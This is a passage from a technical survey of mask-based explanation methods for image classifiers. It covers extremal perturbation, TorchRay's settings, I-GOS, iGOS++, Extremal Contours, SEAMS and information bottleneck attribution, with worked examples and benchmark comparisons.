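The selective mask has a loss of 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.06. The grey mask has 7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49 = 2.10, or 35 times as much. With a large enough weight, the loss therefore forces the mask to be nearly binary as well as the right size. Dynamask, a later method for time series, uses the same loss.

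The optimizer can still compute gradients after the values are sorted. The slope for each pixel is twice the difference between its value and the target at its sorted position. In the selective mask, the pixel at 0.8 has a slope of −0.4, which pushes it up towards 1, and the pixels at 0.1 have slopes of 0.2, which push them down towards 0. Backpropagation then returns each slope to the pixel it came from.

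The method now maximizes f[m] − λ·(area loss), which brings back a weight, λ. In the 2017 method the weight sets the size of the mask, but here the target vector does that, and λ only has to be large enough to enforce it. Fong and colleagues compare λ to a barrier and make it as large as they can without causing numerical problems.

Facebook's *Source code for torchray.attribution.extremal_perturbation*, which implements the method in the TorchRay library, averages the squared differences instead of adding them up. The penalty for a binary mask that exceeds its target by 1 percent of the area therefore starts at 300 × 0.01 = 3 logit units. By the last step, λ has grown to about 4,900 and the penalty to 49 units. For comparison, the porcupine logits all lie below about 35.

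### Masks that fill their budget

The loss penalizes a mask for being too small just as it does for being too large. *Disentangling Where and When* (Vasu, Raffa and Tadepalli, 2026) proves that the area of an optimized mask differs from its target by at most L·√N/(2λ), where L limits how steeply the prediction term can change. A large λ therefore forces the area close to the target, even if the classifier needs less of the input.

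Vasu and colleagues explain video classifiers and want masks smaller than the area budget where possible, so they penalize only values above the target. On EPIC-Kitchens, a collection of kitchen videos, their masks kept 10.3 percent of the pixels, compared with 50.4 percent for extremal perturbation on the same network. The comparison is a little unfair because extremal perturbation was apparently run with a single large target area, without the sweep meant to find a smaller one.

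A drawback of the one-sided loss is that it doesn't push mask values up to 1. In the ten-pixel example, a mask with three values of 0.5 and seven zeros has a one-sided loss of 0, while the original loss is 0.75. Something else therefore has to make the mask binary. Vasu and colleagues pass their mask values through an S-shaped function that gets steeper during the optimization.

### Smooth masks by max-convolution

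The area loss doesn't constrain where the selected pixels lie, so an adversarial pattern of thousands of scattered specks would have an area loss of zero if it covered the right area. A smoothness penalty would bring back a second weight to tune, so Fong and colleagues instead build smoothness into the mask itself. The optimizer adjusts a small grid of values, which a fixed formula expands into the full mask. In TorchRay, the grid for a 224 by 224 image has 32 by 32 cells.

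The usual way to smooth a mask is to replace each value with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. With weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, a row of 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 becomes 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 0, so even the centre of the selected region is half blurred. The blur in the 2017 method also weakens single cells this way, but the weakening is a bigger problem here because the area loss pushes mask values towards 0 and 1.

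Max-convolution takes the largest weighted value instead of the average:

M(u) = max over v of k(u − v)·m(v)

Here m is the mask before smoothing, M is the mask after smoothing, and the kernel k equals 1 at its centre and falls off with distance. With kernel values of 0.5, 1 and 0.5, the row becomes 0, 0.5, 1, 0.5, 0, which has soft edges while the centre stays at 1.

Fong and colleagues prove two properties of this operation. M is never below m, so the smoothing leaves a value of 1 unchanged. M also never changes faster from one pixel to the next than the kernel does, because every value of M comes from a scaled copy of the kernel. TorchRay's kernel falls by at most 0.058 per pixel, so going from fully kept to fully blurred should take at least 17 pixels. This limit on the rate of change is only approximate in the code, which cuts the kernel off around 30 pixels from the centre, before it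 reaches zero.

An exact maximum causes trouble for the optimizer, because each pixel passes its gradient to only one cell of the grid. Fong and colleagues therefore use a smooth maximum:

smax(f) = Σ fᵢ·e^(fᵢ/T) / Σ e^(fᵢ/T)

This is a weighted average that favours the larger values, and the temperature T controls how strongly. For the two values 1 and 0.8, a very high temperature gives the plain average of 0.9, T = 1 gives 0.91, and the standard setting of T = 1/20 gives 0.996, which is almost the maximum, but other cells also receive gradients.

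Smooth edges also affect the shape of the region. A mask that has to fade from 1 to 0 can't match the binary target exactly, so some loss always remains along the boundary. In *Supplementary Materials for "Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks"* (2019), Fong and colleagues point out that this favours compact masks. For example, splitting one disc into four smaller ones with the same total area doubles the length of the boundary and so roughly doubles the remaining loss.

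### The blur pyramid

The strength of the blur at each pixel depends on its mask value, and computing a separate blur for every pixel at every step would be slow. The method therefore blurs the whole image in advance at several strengths and stacks the copies into a "perturbation pyramid". It then computes each pixel's value from the two copies closest to the strength set by the mask.

TorchRay uses eight copies of the image, with blur ranging from a standard deviation of 20 pixels down to none. A pixel with a mask value of 0.5 gets the average of its values in the copies blurred by 11.4 and 8.6 pixels. The library can fade the image to black instead of blurring it.

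### Settings and a missing minus sign

The published experiments mostly use VGG16, an ImageNet classifier, and the preservation objective. The optimizer starts from a mask of all ones and runs a separate search for each area. TorchRay's defaults differ in several ways:

| Setting | Published paper | TorchRay default |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 1,600 | 800 |
| λ | 300, doubled after one third and two thirds of the steps | 300, multiplied by 1.0035 at every step |
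| Final λ | 1,200 | about 4,900 |
| Areas | 5, 10, 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent | 10 percent |
| Kernel profile | exp(max(0, z − 1)²/4) | exp(−2·max(0, z − 0.5)²) |

In the kernel profiles, z is the distance from the centre divided by the kernel width, which is 21 pixels in TorchRay. The formula in the paper can't be right as printed, because it gives e¹ = 2.7 at z = 3 and keeps growing with distance, while Fong and colleagues say the kernel should be flat in the centre and then decay. The proof about smoothness also requires a kernel that never exceeds 1. With a minus sign in the exponent, the kernel decays with distance and its value at z = 3 is 0.37.

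TorchRay's version has the minus sign, so its omission from the printed formula is almost certainly a mistake. Even with the sign corrected, the paper's kernel gives 0.78 at z = 2, while TorchRay's gives 0.01, so the same kernel width produces much broader spots with the paper's formula. The code is a better starting point for reproducing the results. Facebook Research archived the TorchRay repository in September 2021, so it can still be read but no longer receives fixes.

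TorchRay also includes a margin around the image when it measures the area. For a 224 by 224 pixel photograph, the mask it sorts is 260 by 260 pixels. Ten percent of that mask is 6,760 pixels, or 13.5 percent of the photograph. A region well inside the image can therefore cover about a third more of it than the nominal area.

### What the sweep revealed

Varying the area shows which parts of an object the classifier uses first. At 5 percent, the masks tended to select the most distinctive part, such as the fretboard of a banjo or the tusk of an elephant. At 20 percent, they usually covered the whole object. Each mask is optimized separately, so the larger masks don't necessarily contain the smaller ones.

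The supplement gives a* for about 60 ImageNet photographs. It was 20 percent for nearly half of them and 10 or 40 percent for most of the others. It was only 5 percent for a mousetrap and a tailed frog. It was 20 percent for one photograph of a vulture but 80 percent for another, and an area that large gives little information about which part of the image matters.

The new masks could also pick out several separate objects in a photograph, whereas the 2017 masks formed a single connected region and sometimes missed the object entirely. Fixing the area probably helped, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect, because the old masks explained GoogLeNet and the new ones explained VGG16.

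Fong and colleagues then tested whether the score ever falls as the area grows. For each ImageNet validation image, they compared the masks for all areas below a*. The scores rose consistently with area in 98.45 percent of the images. They concluded that the network mostly integrates evidence monotonically.

The figure is less impressive than it sounds, because many images may face little or no test. If the test used the six standard areas, an image with an a* of 10 percent has only one smaller area, 5 percent, so it passes automatically with nothing to compare. An image with an a* of 20 percent gets one comparison, between 5 and 10 percent. In the supplement's examples, about a third of the images fall into the first group and nearly half into the second.

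The test also stops just where the pattern is likely to break. The best 20 percent of the porcupine photograph scores higher than the whole photograph, so the score has to fall somewhere between 20 and 100 percent. The result doesn't contradict Kelly and Chockler's example, in which ResNet50 mistook a ladybug for a newt when a few more pixels were shown, because they added particular pixels to a fixed set, while the sweep chooses the best region separately for each area.

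### Masks over channels

The same loss can select parts of a hidden layer. Each layer of an image network consists of channels, which are small maps of where some learned pattern occurs. Fong and colleagues used a layer of GoogLeNet with 528 channels of 14 by 14 values. They multiplied each channel by its own mask value, so removed channels become zero instead of being blurred, and the area a is the number of channels kept. Channels have no natural neighbours, so this version needs no smoothing.

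The optimizer ran for 300 steps, with λ rising from 0 to 1,500 over the first half. The sweep covered 21 sizes, from a single channel to all 528. For a photograph of a Leonberg, a large dog breed, 25 channels (less than 5 percent of the layer) were enough to match the original logit.

Channel numbers alone are hard to interpret, so Fong and colleagues generated an image that strongly activates the selected channels and compared it with one generated from the whole layer. The differences show which features the selected channels encode. They also averaged the masks over all images of a class to find its most important channel, which was channel 466 for chickadees and channel 124 for African elephants.

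The supplement shows about 40 more examples, which needed between 1 and 100 channels, and 17 of them needed only one. These counts may be misleading, because the printed class names don't seem to match the photographs. For instance, one caption mentions two snakes and a crib, but the labels in that group include "chain mail", "skunk" and "cassette player". If the masks were optimized for the printed classes, it isn't surprising that one channel was often enough, because the original image would have a low logit for a class that isn't in it.

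### Whether a smaller mask could work

Fong and colleagues argue that because the mask at a* is the smallest one that reaches the target, no smaller mask gives an equally high score, so this single mask describes a whole family of edits to the image. This would follow if the optimizer always found the best mask for each area and the sweep covered every possible area, but neither is true in practice.

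The sweep tests only six areas. An a* of 20 percent means that the search at 10 percent failed, but a mask covering 12 percent might have succeeded. For the porcupine, the plotted curve suggests that about 15 percent would be enough.

The optimizer also searches locally through a complicated landscape, so a failed search at 10 percent doesn't prove that no such mask exists. Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) show in *One Explanation is Not Enough* that heat maps can miss small sufficient regions. They divided each image into 49 patches and used a beam search, which builds regions patch by patch and keeps the most promising ones at each stage. A region counted as sufficient if VGG, the same type of network, kept at least 90 percent of its original confidence. The search found a sufficient region of ten patches or fewer in about 80 percent of ImageNet validation images. Regions taken from two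 kinds of heat map, one made by the mask optimizer I-GOS, were sufficient at that size in only about 50 percent of images.

Shitole and colleagues didn't test extremal perturbation, which might have done better. But their results also show that the smallest region isn't always unique. In 15 percent of the images, their widest search found two sufficient regions with no patch in common, and in another 3 percent it found three or four. So even when a* is correct, its mask may be only one of several possible answers.

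The claim also covers only smooth masks. In TorchRay, a single fully kept cell produces a spot about 46 pixels wide, measured where the mask value drops to 0.5. Suppose the classifier recognizes a pole 6 pixels wide and 200 pixels tall. The pole covers 2.4 percent of a 224 by 224 image, but a smooth mask along its length is about 46 pixels wide and covers 18 percent. The area found by the sweep would be several times that of the pole, and the mask would include a good deal of sky. Halving the kernel width would roughly halve the mask's area.

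Running the search again at a few areas just below a*, starting from different masks, would take little compute. If any run reaches the target score, the reported a* was too large. If none does, the claim is more plausible but not proven.

### The settings that remain

The paper's abstract says that the new constraint and the smooth masks "remove all tunable hyper-parameters from the optimization problem". Kolek and colleagues, who used TorchRay for their comparison with shearlet masks, call the area the method's only hyperparameter. Sarpong and Commey claim more narrowly that fixing the area avoids sensitivity to λ.

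The narrower claim is largely right, but only if λ is large compared with the score. An initial λ of 300 suits logits. A probability score can change by at most 1, which equals the penalty for missing the target area by a third of a percent. All the mask values start at 1, so their order is almost arbitrary at first, and only the score provides information about which pixels to keep. The area loss might fix the selection before a weak score has enough influence.

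The broader claim is true only of the weights in the 2017 objective. Users still have to choose the kernel width, the strongest blur, the areas to test and the target score, and each choice can change the result. For example, TorchRay's strongest blur is 20 pixels wide, twice the width Fong and Vedaldi used. It removes 55 percent of the contrast from stripes that repeat every 100 pixels, while the 10-pixel blur removes 18 percent. The stronger blur leaves less evidence in the background, so the mask may have to keep more of the image to reach the same score.

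The target score matters just as much. Requiring the full original logit is strict, because a classifier can be almost certain of a class at a much lower logit. Lowering the target to 90 percent of the original would either shrink a* or leave it unchanged. The result for the vulture in the supplement, where a* is 80 percent, might be quite different with this target.

The chosen area also changes what a mask appears to show. In the elephant example, a 5 percent mask suggests that the network responds to tusks, and a 20 percent mask that it responds to elephants. Contour masks involve the same trade-off, since Karimzadeh and colleagues found that fixing a smaller area preserved less of the network's original output. Showing several areas side by side avoids choosing one, and TorchRay can optimize them all in a single batch.

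Artifacts seem to depend more on the mask's smoothness than on its area. Kolek and colleagues counted artificial edges and got consistent results for smooth masks with areas of 5, 10 and 20 percent. A narrower kernel would let the mask follow thin objects more closely, but it would also let the optimizer produce more patterns. Fong and colleagues fixed the kernel width and didn't report how the masks change when it varies, so it is worth trying at least two widths when explaining images with fine detail.

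## Later mask shapes and optimizers

Extremal perturbation fixes a mask's size, but its optimizer follows the local gradient, and its masks have about a thousand free values. I-GOS and iGOS++ changed the direction of each optimization step, while contours, coordinate networks and SEAMS changed how the free values produce a mask.

### I-GOS and the averaged gradient

Qi, Khorram and Li (2019), in *Visualizing Deep Networks by Optimizing with Integrated Gradients*, kept the deletion objective of the 2017 method and replaced its gradient. Their method, I-GOS, uses a fact that ordinary gradient descent ignores: blurring the whole image brings the score close to its minimum, and only the penalties rule that solution out. I-GOS therefore pulls the mask towards full blur at every step and lets the penalties restore whatever doesn't matter. The update is

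m ← m − η·(G + slope of the penalties), where G = (1/20)·Σ f′[(s/20)·m] for s = 1 to 20

Here η is the step size and f′ is the slope of the score at a given mask. G averages this slope over 20 masks on the straight line from the current mask to full blur. The averaging comes from integrated gradients, an older method that computes such an average once and displays it as a heat map.

In the earlier example where descent from the full image stalled at a slope of 0.034, the average slope over 20 points is 0.87. That is well above the penalty of 0.1, so I-GOS starts removing the element immediately. For the two redundant dogs, the slope at the full image is zero, but the average is about 0.48 for each dog. I-GOS can therefore start from the unmasked photograph, without the central disc that biased the 2017 masks.

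The averaged direction isn't the true gradient and can point uphill. I-GOS therefore uses a line search, which tries a long step first and shortens it until the whole objective falls by enough or the step reaches a minimum length. Qi and colleagues have no proof that the method converges, though they never saw it diverge. They show that if the score is quadratic with its minimum at full blur, the averaged direction is the ordinary gradient multiplied by a constant (0.525 when averaging over 20 points). Averaging can therefore give a better direction only when a real network's score doesn't have this simple shape.

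The clearest evidence for the new optimizer, I-GOS, is that it reaches a lower final loss than the 2017 method. On VGG19, with 28 by 28 masks and the same penalty weights, I-GOS reached a total loss of 0.224, compared with 0.335 for the 2017 method. I-GOS also reached the lower loss at two stronger settings, and it needed at most 15 steps, while the older method took up to 500.

The gain in mask quality is less clear. With each method at its own best penalty weights, I-GOS had a deletion area of 0.090, against 0.106 for the 2017 method, and an insertion area of 0.570, against 0.534. But its weights were 100 times as large. At the weights that suited the 2017 method, I-GOS kept its advantage in deletion (0.083 against 0.106), but its insertion area fell to 0.542. Much of the improvement in insertion therefore came from stronger penalties, which I-GOS tolerated better.

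I-GOS still needs defences against artifacts. When Qi and colleagues removed the smoothness penalty from 224 by 224 masks, the masks became slightly better at destroying the prediction (the deletion area fell from 0.034 to 0.031) but worse at marking evidence for it (the insertion area fell from 0.525 to 0.371). I-GOS also adds fresh noise to the image at each of the 20 points. Without the noise, the insertion area fell to 0.419 at full resolution but hardly changed at 28 by 28. The method usually works poorly when the network's confidence is below 0.01 or its prediction is wrong.

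### iGOS++ and the two tied masks

Khorram, Lawson and Li's *iGOS++* (2020) adds preservation to I-GOS. It optimizes a deletion mask a and a preservation mask b, both of which mark the selected region with low values, and minimizes

f[a] − f[1 − b] + f[a·b] − f[1 − a·b] + penalties on a·b

The term f[a] is the score after blurring the region that a selects, and f[1 − b] is the score when only the region that b selects stays sharp. The product a·b is low wherever either mask is low, so it selects both regions. The remaining score terms require that the score fall when this combined region is blurred and stay high when only this region is sharp. If an image contains two dogs and either one is enough for a high score, the combined mask therefore covers both. The penalties apply only to the product, so a pixel that both masks select adds to the area only once, which encourages the masks to overlap.

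Integrated gradients work for both halves of the objective because setting a and b to zero blurs the whole image in the deletion terms and restores it in the preservation terms. iGOS++ also weakens the smoothness penalty along strong edges in the image, which helps with thin objects.

Khorram and colleagues applied the method to a network that diagnosed COVID-19 from chest X-rays and found that the network sometimes relied on characters printed on the images. Cleaning the data improved the network's precision and recall.

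The project's code, *IGOS pp*, also includes Jiang, Khorram and Li's 2023 version for object detectors. This version uses Nesterov acceleration, which carries momentum from earlier steps. The sample command runs only five steps, with five interpolation points each.

More recently, iGOS++ has served as a baseline for vision-language models, which answer questions about images in text. In *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026), iGOS++ took about 22 seconds per example on both Qwen2.5-VL-3B and LLaVA-v1.5-7B, roughly twice as long as a competing heat-map method. Vision-language models can sometimes answer from the question alone, which leaves no evidence in the image for a mask to find, a problem that is rare with ordinary classifiers. *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?* (2025) checks for this problem by measuring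 how far the probability of the answer falls when the model receives no visual information.

### Extremal Contours

Karimzadeh and colleagues took the idea of a coarse mask much further in November 2025. Their method, Extremal Contours, draws one closed outline around a movable centre. At angle θ, the distance from the centre to the outline is

r(θ) = r₀ + Σ (aₖ·cos kθ + bₖ·sin kθ) for k = 1 to K

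The region is star-shaped, which means that a straight line from the centre to any point in the region never leaves it. The centre takes two numbers, the base radius r₀ one and the waves 2K, for a total of 2K + 3. With the standard K = 5, that is 13 numbers, compared with 1,024 in TorchRay's grid. If r₀ is 0.5 and the only wave is 0.2·cos 2θ, the radius varies between 0.7 and 0.3 and the region is a rough oval. (The published method also limits how far the waves can move the outline.)

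The mask is close to 1 inside the outline and close to 0 outside, with an edge that sharpens during the optimization. The printed formula has the opposite sign and would keep the outside instead. The loss is

−cos(e_kept, e) + cos(e_removed, e) + λₐ·area + λᵣ·Σ k²·(aₖ² + bₖ²)

where e is the network's feature vector for the original image, e_kept the vector when only the region stays sharp, and e_removed the vector when the region is blurred. This is a hybrid objective for the features instead of a class score. A contour therefore shows what preserves the network's overall description of the image, not why it chose "truck" over "bus". The last term discourages wiggly outlines, since a wave with k = 5 adds 25 times as much as an equally large wave with k = 1.

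The area weight λₐ is 1/(1 − cos(e_kept, e)), up to a limit of 5. It is 1 at a cosine similarity of 0, 2 at 0.5, and 5 from 0.8 upwards, so the method penalizes area strongly only once the kept region preserves the features. For a fixed area a, the method penalizes |area − a| instead. Unlike extremal perturbation, it doesn't need to sort mask values, because the area follows directly from the radius.

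Karimzadeh and colleagues compared contours with smooth extremal masks using relevance mass, the share of a map's total weight that lies inside a human annotation of the object.

| Images | Network | Contour | Smooth extremal mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | ResNet-50, supervised | **0.602** | 0.514 |
| COCO | DINO, self-supervised | **0.652** | 0.538 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50, supervised | 0.779 | **0.806** |
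| ImageNet | DINO, self-supervised | **0.814** | 0.758 |

Each dataset had only 100 images, and the 95 percent confidence intervals overlap in all four rows. Relevance mass also measures agreement with people, so a compact blob on the object scores well whether or not the network needs all of it. The evidence on faithfulness is weaker. The abstract of the 2026 conference version by Karimzadeh and colleagues reports positive faithfulness correlations for DINO. The main results give 0.045, but the appendix gives −0.033 for the same test, with an interval that includes zero.

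An outline defined by 13 numbers can't produce scattered specks. In one test, contours from nine starting points settled on the same object. However, the method handles elongated objects poorly, even with several contours at once, partly because it has a minimum radius of 0.1 on a scale where the image is 2 units wide. In a 224-pixel image, this radius is 11 pixels, so a region is at least 22 pixels across at its centre, too wide for a pole 6 pixels thick. Star-shaped regions also can't follow deep notches or leave out holes.

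### Masks from a coordinate network

In *Generating visual explanations from deep networks using implicit neural representations*, Byra and Skibbe (2025) produced the mask with an implicit neural representation, a small network that takes a point's coordinates and returns the mask value there. The network has five hidden layers of 256 neurons and more than 262,000 weights, over five times the number of pixels in a 224 by 224 image. The mask is smooth because the network's output is filtered and because the network tends to give nearby points similar values.

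The network also receives the desired area as an input. During training, Byra and Skibbe choose this area at random between 2.5 and 20 percent and apply the area loss from extremal perturbation. One trained network can then produce a mask for any area in that range. As the area increases, the region grows gradually, whereas with separate extremal searches it can jump from one part of an object to another.

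On 752 ImageNet photographs, 68 percent of the average mask lay inside the object, compared with 63 percent for extremal perturbation. On 2,230 difficult photographs from the PASCAL VOC collection, the figures were 44 and 46 percent, not a significant difference. The main benefit is therefore the family of related masks rather than better localization.

Byra and Skibbe also searched for alternative explanations by penalizing overlap with masks they had already found. For a photograph of a boat, the search returned parts of the boat and then the surrounding sky and water. The share of the mask inside the object fell from 68 percent for the first mask to 42 percent for the second and 30 percent for the third. Even without this penalty, different starting weights sometimes produced masks that did not overlap.

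### SEAMS and its learned budget

Trędowicz and colleagues released SEAMS in July 2026 and revised it in October. It goes back to one free value ℓ per pixel, without a coarse grid or a smoothness penalty, and makes the pixels compete for a shared budget α:

u = log(1 + e^ℓ), m = α·u/mean(u), cut off at 1

Suppose an image has ten pixels and α is 0.2. If two pixels have u = 9 and the other eight have u = 0.25, the mean of u is 2 and the mask values are 0.9 and 0.025. Raising u to 19 for the first two pixels doubles the mean to 4. Their mask values rise to 0.95, while the other eight fall to 0.0125 even though their u stays the same. Because raising some mask values lowers the others, the masks become nearly binary without a sorted target.

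The optimizer learns the area budget α along with the mask, starting from 0.25, and minimizes the squared change in the chosen output plus 2α. The factor of 2 is still chosen by hand, and it sets the trade-off between area and accuracy. One percent of the image adds 0.02 to the loss, as much as a change of 0.14 in a class probability (0.14² ≈ 0.02).

SEAMS fills the removed area with two altered copies of the same photograph. One is heavily blurred. The other, the distractor, is rotated, swirled and recoloured differently at every step. For a pixel with mask value m, the distractor's share is the smaller of the budget α and 1 − m, and the blur gets the rest. The distractor should discourage masks that depend on the colours and textures left in a blurred image, but its share shrinks with the budget. A fully removed pixel is 25 percent distractor at the initial α of 0.25 and 1.5 percent at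 0.015, the average final budget for a class probability on ViT-B/16, a mid-sized vision transformer.

### How the methods compare at 10 percent

The revised paper includes a benchmark of older mask methods. It keeps the pixels that each method ranks highest, fills in the rest with ROAD and records the class probability in percent. A separate test removes the most relevant pixels first and measures the area under the curve. These are the results for ViT-B/16:

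| Method | Top 10% kept (higher is better) | Top 20% kept (higher is better) | Most relevant removed first (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEAMS | **74.2** | **80.2** | 39.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 51.0 | 75.3 | 51.2 |
| iGOS++ | 42.8 | 67.5 | **27.4** |
| Extremal perturbation | 23.7 | 47.7 | 44.4 |

SEAMS is clearly best at preserving the predicted class with few pixels, which is what it optimizes. iGOS++, which also optimizes deletion, is better at ranking pixels by how much their removal lowers the class score.

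Extremal perturbation's score of 23.7 partly reflects the shape of its masks. ROAD can rebuild much of an image from scattered pixels, but not from one compact region. On the smaller ViT-S/16, keeping a random 10 percent of the pixels gave a probability of 51.6 percent, while keeping a solid box in the centre gave 13.5 percent. SEAMS scored 58.8 on the same model, only 7 points above random pixels. A smooth extremal mask is compact like the box, so a test that blurred the background might narrow the gap considerably.

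On the same test, SEAMS oddly scored 79.6 on 100 images after both 50 and 200 steps, but only 73.1 after 500. Trędowicz and colleagues explain that a longer optimization gives a sparser mask, which ranks fewer pixels. Ten percent of a 224 by 224 image is 5,018 pixels, while a budget of 1.5 percent covers about 750. The remaining 4,000 or so then come from pixels with mask values near zero, whose order means little. A mask from a short run still has graded values over a larger area. Its pixels may also be more spread out, which would help its ROAD score.

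This explanation is plausible, though they did not test it separately. It fits their other measure, in which removing the least relevant pixels first gave an area of 64.9 after 50 steps and 68.3 after 500 (higher is better). So 50 steps are enough for a rough ranking, but this result doesn't show that stopping there finds a better minimal region.

### Agreement between runs and between networks

Two SEAMS masks of equal size share about 75 percent of their pixels when they differ only in random seed, and about 23 percent when one is from ViT-S/16 and the other from ConvNeXt-Tiny. These percentages are calculated from the earlier intersection-over-union values of about 0.6 and 0.13. Masks that preserve the patch vectors overlapped slightly less between seeds, with intersection-over-union values of 0.56 and 0.52 on the two networks.

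Some variation between seeds is unavoidable when evidence is redundant, because masks that select different strawberries in a basket can score equally well on the objective.

The low overlap between masks shows that the optimizer finds different regions for different networks. Trędowicz and colleagues conclude that different architectures often rely on different evidence, but a preservation mask shows only that a region is enough for the prediction. Either region might be enough for both networks. The transfer test suggests this, since masks from ConvNeXt-Tiny gave a class probability of 60.3 percent on ViT-S/16, slightly more than the 58.8 percent from ViT-S/16's own masks. Deletion masks would better test what each network relies on.

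### Cost per image and when each method is worth it

| Method | Seconds per image | Graphics card | Timed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 mask method | 17.0 | GTX 1080 Ti | Qi and colleagues |
| I-GOS | 6.1 | GTX 1080 Ti | Qi and colleagues |
| Extremal perturbation | 6.1 | RTX 3090 | Karimzadeh and colleagues |
| Extremal Contours | 8.6 | RTX 3090 | Karimzadeh and colleagues |
| Extremal perturbation | 40.4 | RTX 3080 | Trędowicz and colleagues |
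| iGOS++ | 21.7 | RTX 3080 | Trędowicz and colleagues |
| SEAMS, 500 steps | 49.4 | RTX 3080 | Trędowicz and colleagues |
| SEAMS, 50 steps | 4.9 | RTX 3080 | Trędowicz and colleagues |
| Coordinate network | about 180 | RTX 4090 | Byra and Skibbe |

Running times are comparable only within the same paper. Extremal perturbation, for example, took 6.1 seconds in one benchmark and 40.4 seconds in another. In the slower benchmark it used 6,000 passes through the network, and Trędowicz and colleagues set the number of passes for SEAMS to match. Running time depends much more on the number of passes than on the number of mask values, which is why a contour with 13 numbers takes longer than a smooth mask with about a thousand.

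SEAMS is the best choice for finding a very small sufficient region in a vision transformer, or for explaining an output other than a class. Fifty steps are enough for a first look at many images, and a full run makes sense when the exact region matters. iGOS++ takes 22 seconds, which is reasonable when the mask should also show what the prediction depends on. It has largely replaced I-GOS, whose remaining advantage is speed.

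A contour is useful when the object is compact and someone, such as a radiologist, has to read or edit the result. A coordinate network takes three minutes, which is hard to justify for a single mask, but the same run produces masks for every area from 2.5 to 20 percent. Extremal perturbation remains the simpler option for one smooth region of a given size.

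## Masking inside the network with noise

Most of the masks so far replace pixels and measure a region by its area. *Restricting the Flow* (Schulz, Sixt and colleagues, 2020) introduced information bottleneck attribution (IBA), which instead replaces activations in a hidden layer with noise and measures in bits how much information about the image still gets through. Extremal perturbation's channel masks also act on a hidden layer, but IBA can produce a map of the image because its mask has a value for every activation rather than one per channel.

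### Noise in place of activations

Let R be an activation in the chosen layer. IBA passes on

Z = m·R + (1 − m)·ε

where ε is random noise from a normal distribution. (The paper writes λ for m.) With m = 0 the next layer receives only noise, which contains nothing about the image. The noise has the same mean μ and variance σ² as the feature normally has, so that the later layers still receive values of a familiar size.

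The optimizer minimizes

−ln p + β·(information passed)

where p is the probability of the class being explained. This is a preservation objective, with information in place of the area penalty.

### The bound on the information

Two definitions are needed. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of a distribution P from a distribution Q is the average of ln(p(z)/q(z)) over values z drawn from P. It is zero if the two are identical and positive otherwise. The mutual information of R and Z measures how much knowing R changes what we expect of Z:

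I[R, Z] = average over R of KL(P(Z|R) ‖ P(Z))

For a given R and m, Z is normal with mean m·R + (1 − m)·μ and standard deviation (1 − m)·σ. P(Z), the distribution of Z over all images, has no usable formula, so Schulz and colleagues substitute a simple distribution Q, in which every activation is independent and normal with mean μ and variance σ². Inserting q(z) into the logarithm gives

ln(p(z|r)/p(z)) = ln(p(z|r)/q(z)) − ln(p(z)/q(z))

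and averaging both sides gives

I[R, Z] = average over R of KL(P(Z|R) ‖ Q) − KL(P(Z) ‖ Q)

The last term cannot be negative, so dropping it can only overestimate the information. What remains compares two normal distributions. For an activation d standard deviations from its mean, it equals

−ln(1 − m) + ((1 − m)² + m²·d²)/2 − 1/2

For an activation two standard deviations above its mean, with m = 0.5, the penalty is −ln 0.5 + (0.25 + 1)/2 − 0.5 = 0.82 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), or 1.18 bits. The penalty is zero at m = 0 and 3.43 nats at m = 0.9. It grows without limit as m approaches 1, because a noise-free copy of a continuous value could carry unlimited information. For an activation exactly at its mean, the penalty at m = 0.5 is only 0.32 nats. An area penalty would be the same for both activations.

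### From one photograph to a heat map

Schulz and colleagues add the noise after layer conv3_4 of ResNet-50 or conv4_1 of VGG-16. Each of these layers has 512 channels of 28 by 28 values, or k = 401,408 activations. The standard β is 10/k. With this β, if every activation passed 0.1 nats, the penalty would be 1, which equals the increase in −ln p when p falls from 1 to 0.37.

Each mask value m is 1/(1 + e^(−α)), and α starts at 5, so m starts at 0.993 and the network is almost undisturbed at first. The optimizer takes ten steps, each on ten copies of the image with different noise, for a total of 100 passes through the network. IBA then adds up the information over all channels at each position and enlarges the result to the size of the image. In a picture of monkeys, the faces received up to 3 bits per pixel, while a tree received close to zero.

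Without smoothing, the mask develops a grid pattern, because pooling and convolutions with a stride greater than one ignore some positions. IBA therefore blurs the mask at every optimization step. This also averages the gradients of neighbouring cells, which blurring only the finished map would not do.

The weight β has a large effect. ResNet-50 originally classified 76.0 percent of the test images correctly. With masks optimized for the correct class, it classified 100 percent correctly at β = 1/k, 98.4 percent at 10/k and 42.7 percent at 100/k. The estimated information fell to about 10, 4 and 1 percent of its starting value, respectively. From 1,000/k upwards, no useful information passes and the map is uniform. Schulz and colleagues attribute the accuracies above 76 percent to the loss of evidence against the correct class. IBA can therefore produce a map for "truck" even when the network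 originally predicted "bus", so the original prediction is worth checking first.

Depth matters too. Later layers have fewer positions, so their maps are blurrier when enlarged.

Schulz and colleagues also trained a second network to predict the mask, which removes the need to optimize a mask for each image. The second network's maps were worse at locating objects, and Schulz and colleagues recommend the per-image version.

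### Results on two networks

The main localization test used 11,849 ImageNet photographs in which a human-drawn box covers less than a third of the image. If the box contains n pixels, the score is the share of the map's n highest-valued pixels that lie inside it. The degradation test replaces square tiles of the image with a constant, once starting with the most relevant tiles and once with the least relevant, and the score is the area between the two resulting curves. Higher scores are better in both tests. The IBA figures below are for β = 10/k.

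| Test | Network | IBA | Best competing method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | ResNet-50 | **0.620** | 0.468 (GuidedGrad-CAM) |
| Box | VGG-16 | **0.593** | 0.441 (LRP) |
| Degradation, 8 by 8 tiles | ResNet-50 | **0.572** | 0.565 (GuidedGrad-CAM) |
| Degradation, 14 by 14 tiles | ResNet-50 | 0.571 | **0.577** (GuidedGrad-CAM) |
| Degradation, 8 by 8 tiles | VGG-16 | **0.582** | 0.555 (GuidedGrad-CAM) |
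| Degradation, 14 by 14 tiles | VGG-16 | **0.585** | 0.576 (GuidedGrad-CAM) |

IBA scores much higher than the other methods on the bounding-box test and about the same on the degradation test. On ResNet-50 with large tiles, even its best setting (0.573) has a slightly lower degradation score than GuidedGrad-CAM. The degradation results slightly favor IBA, because Schulz and colleagues tuned its settings on that measure but left the other methods at their authors' recommended values. The box results don't have this bias, but they measure agreement with boxes drawn by people.

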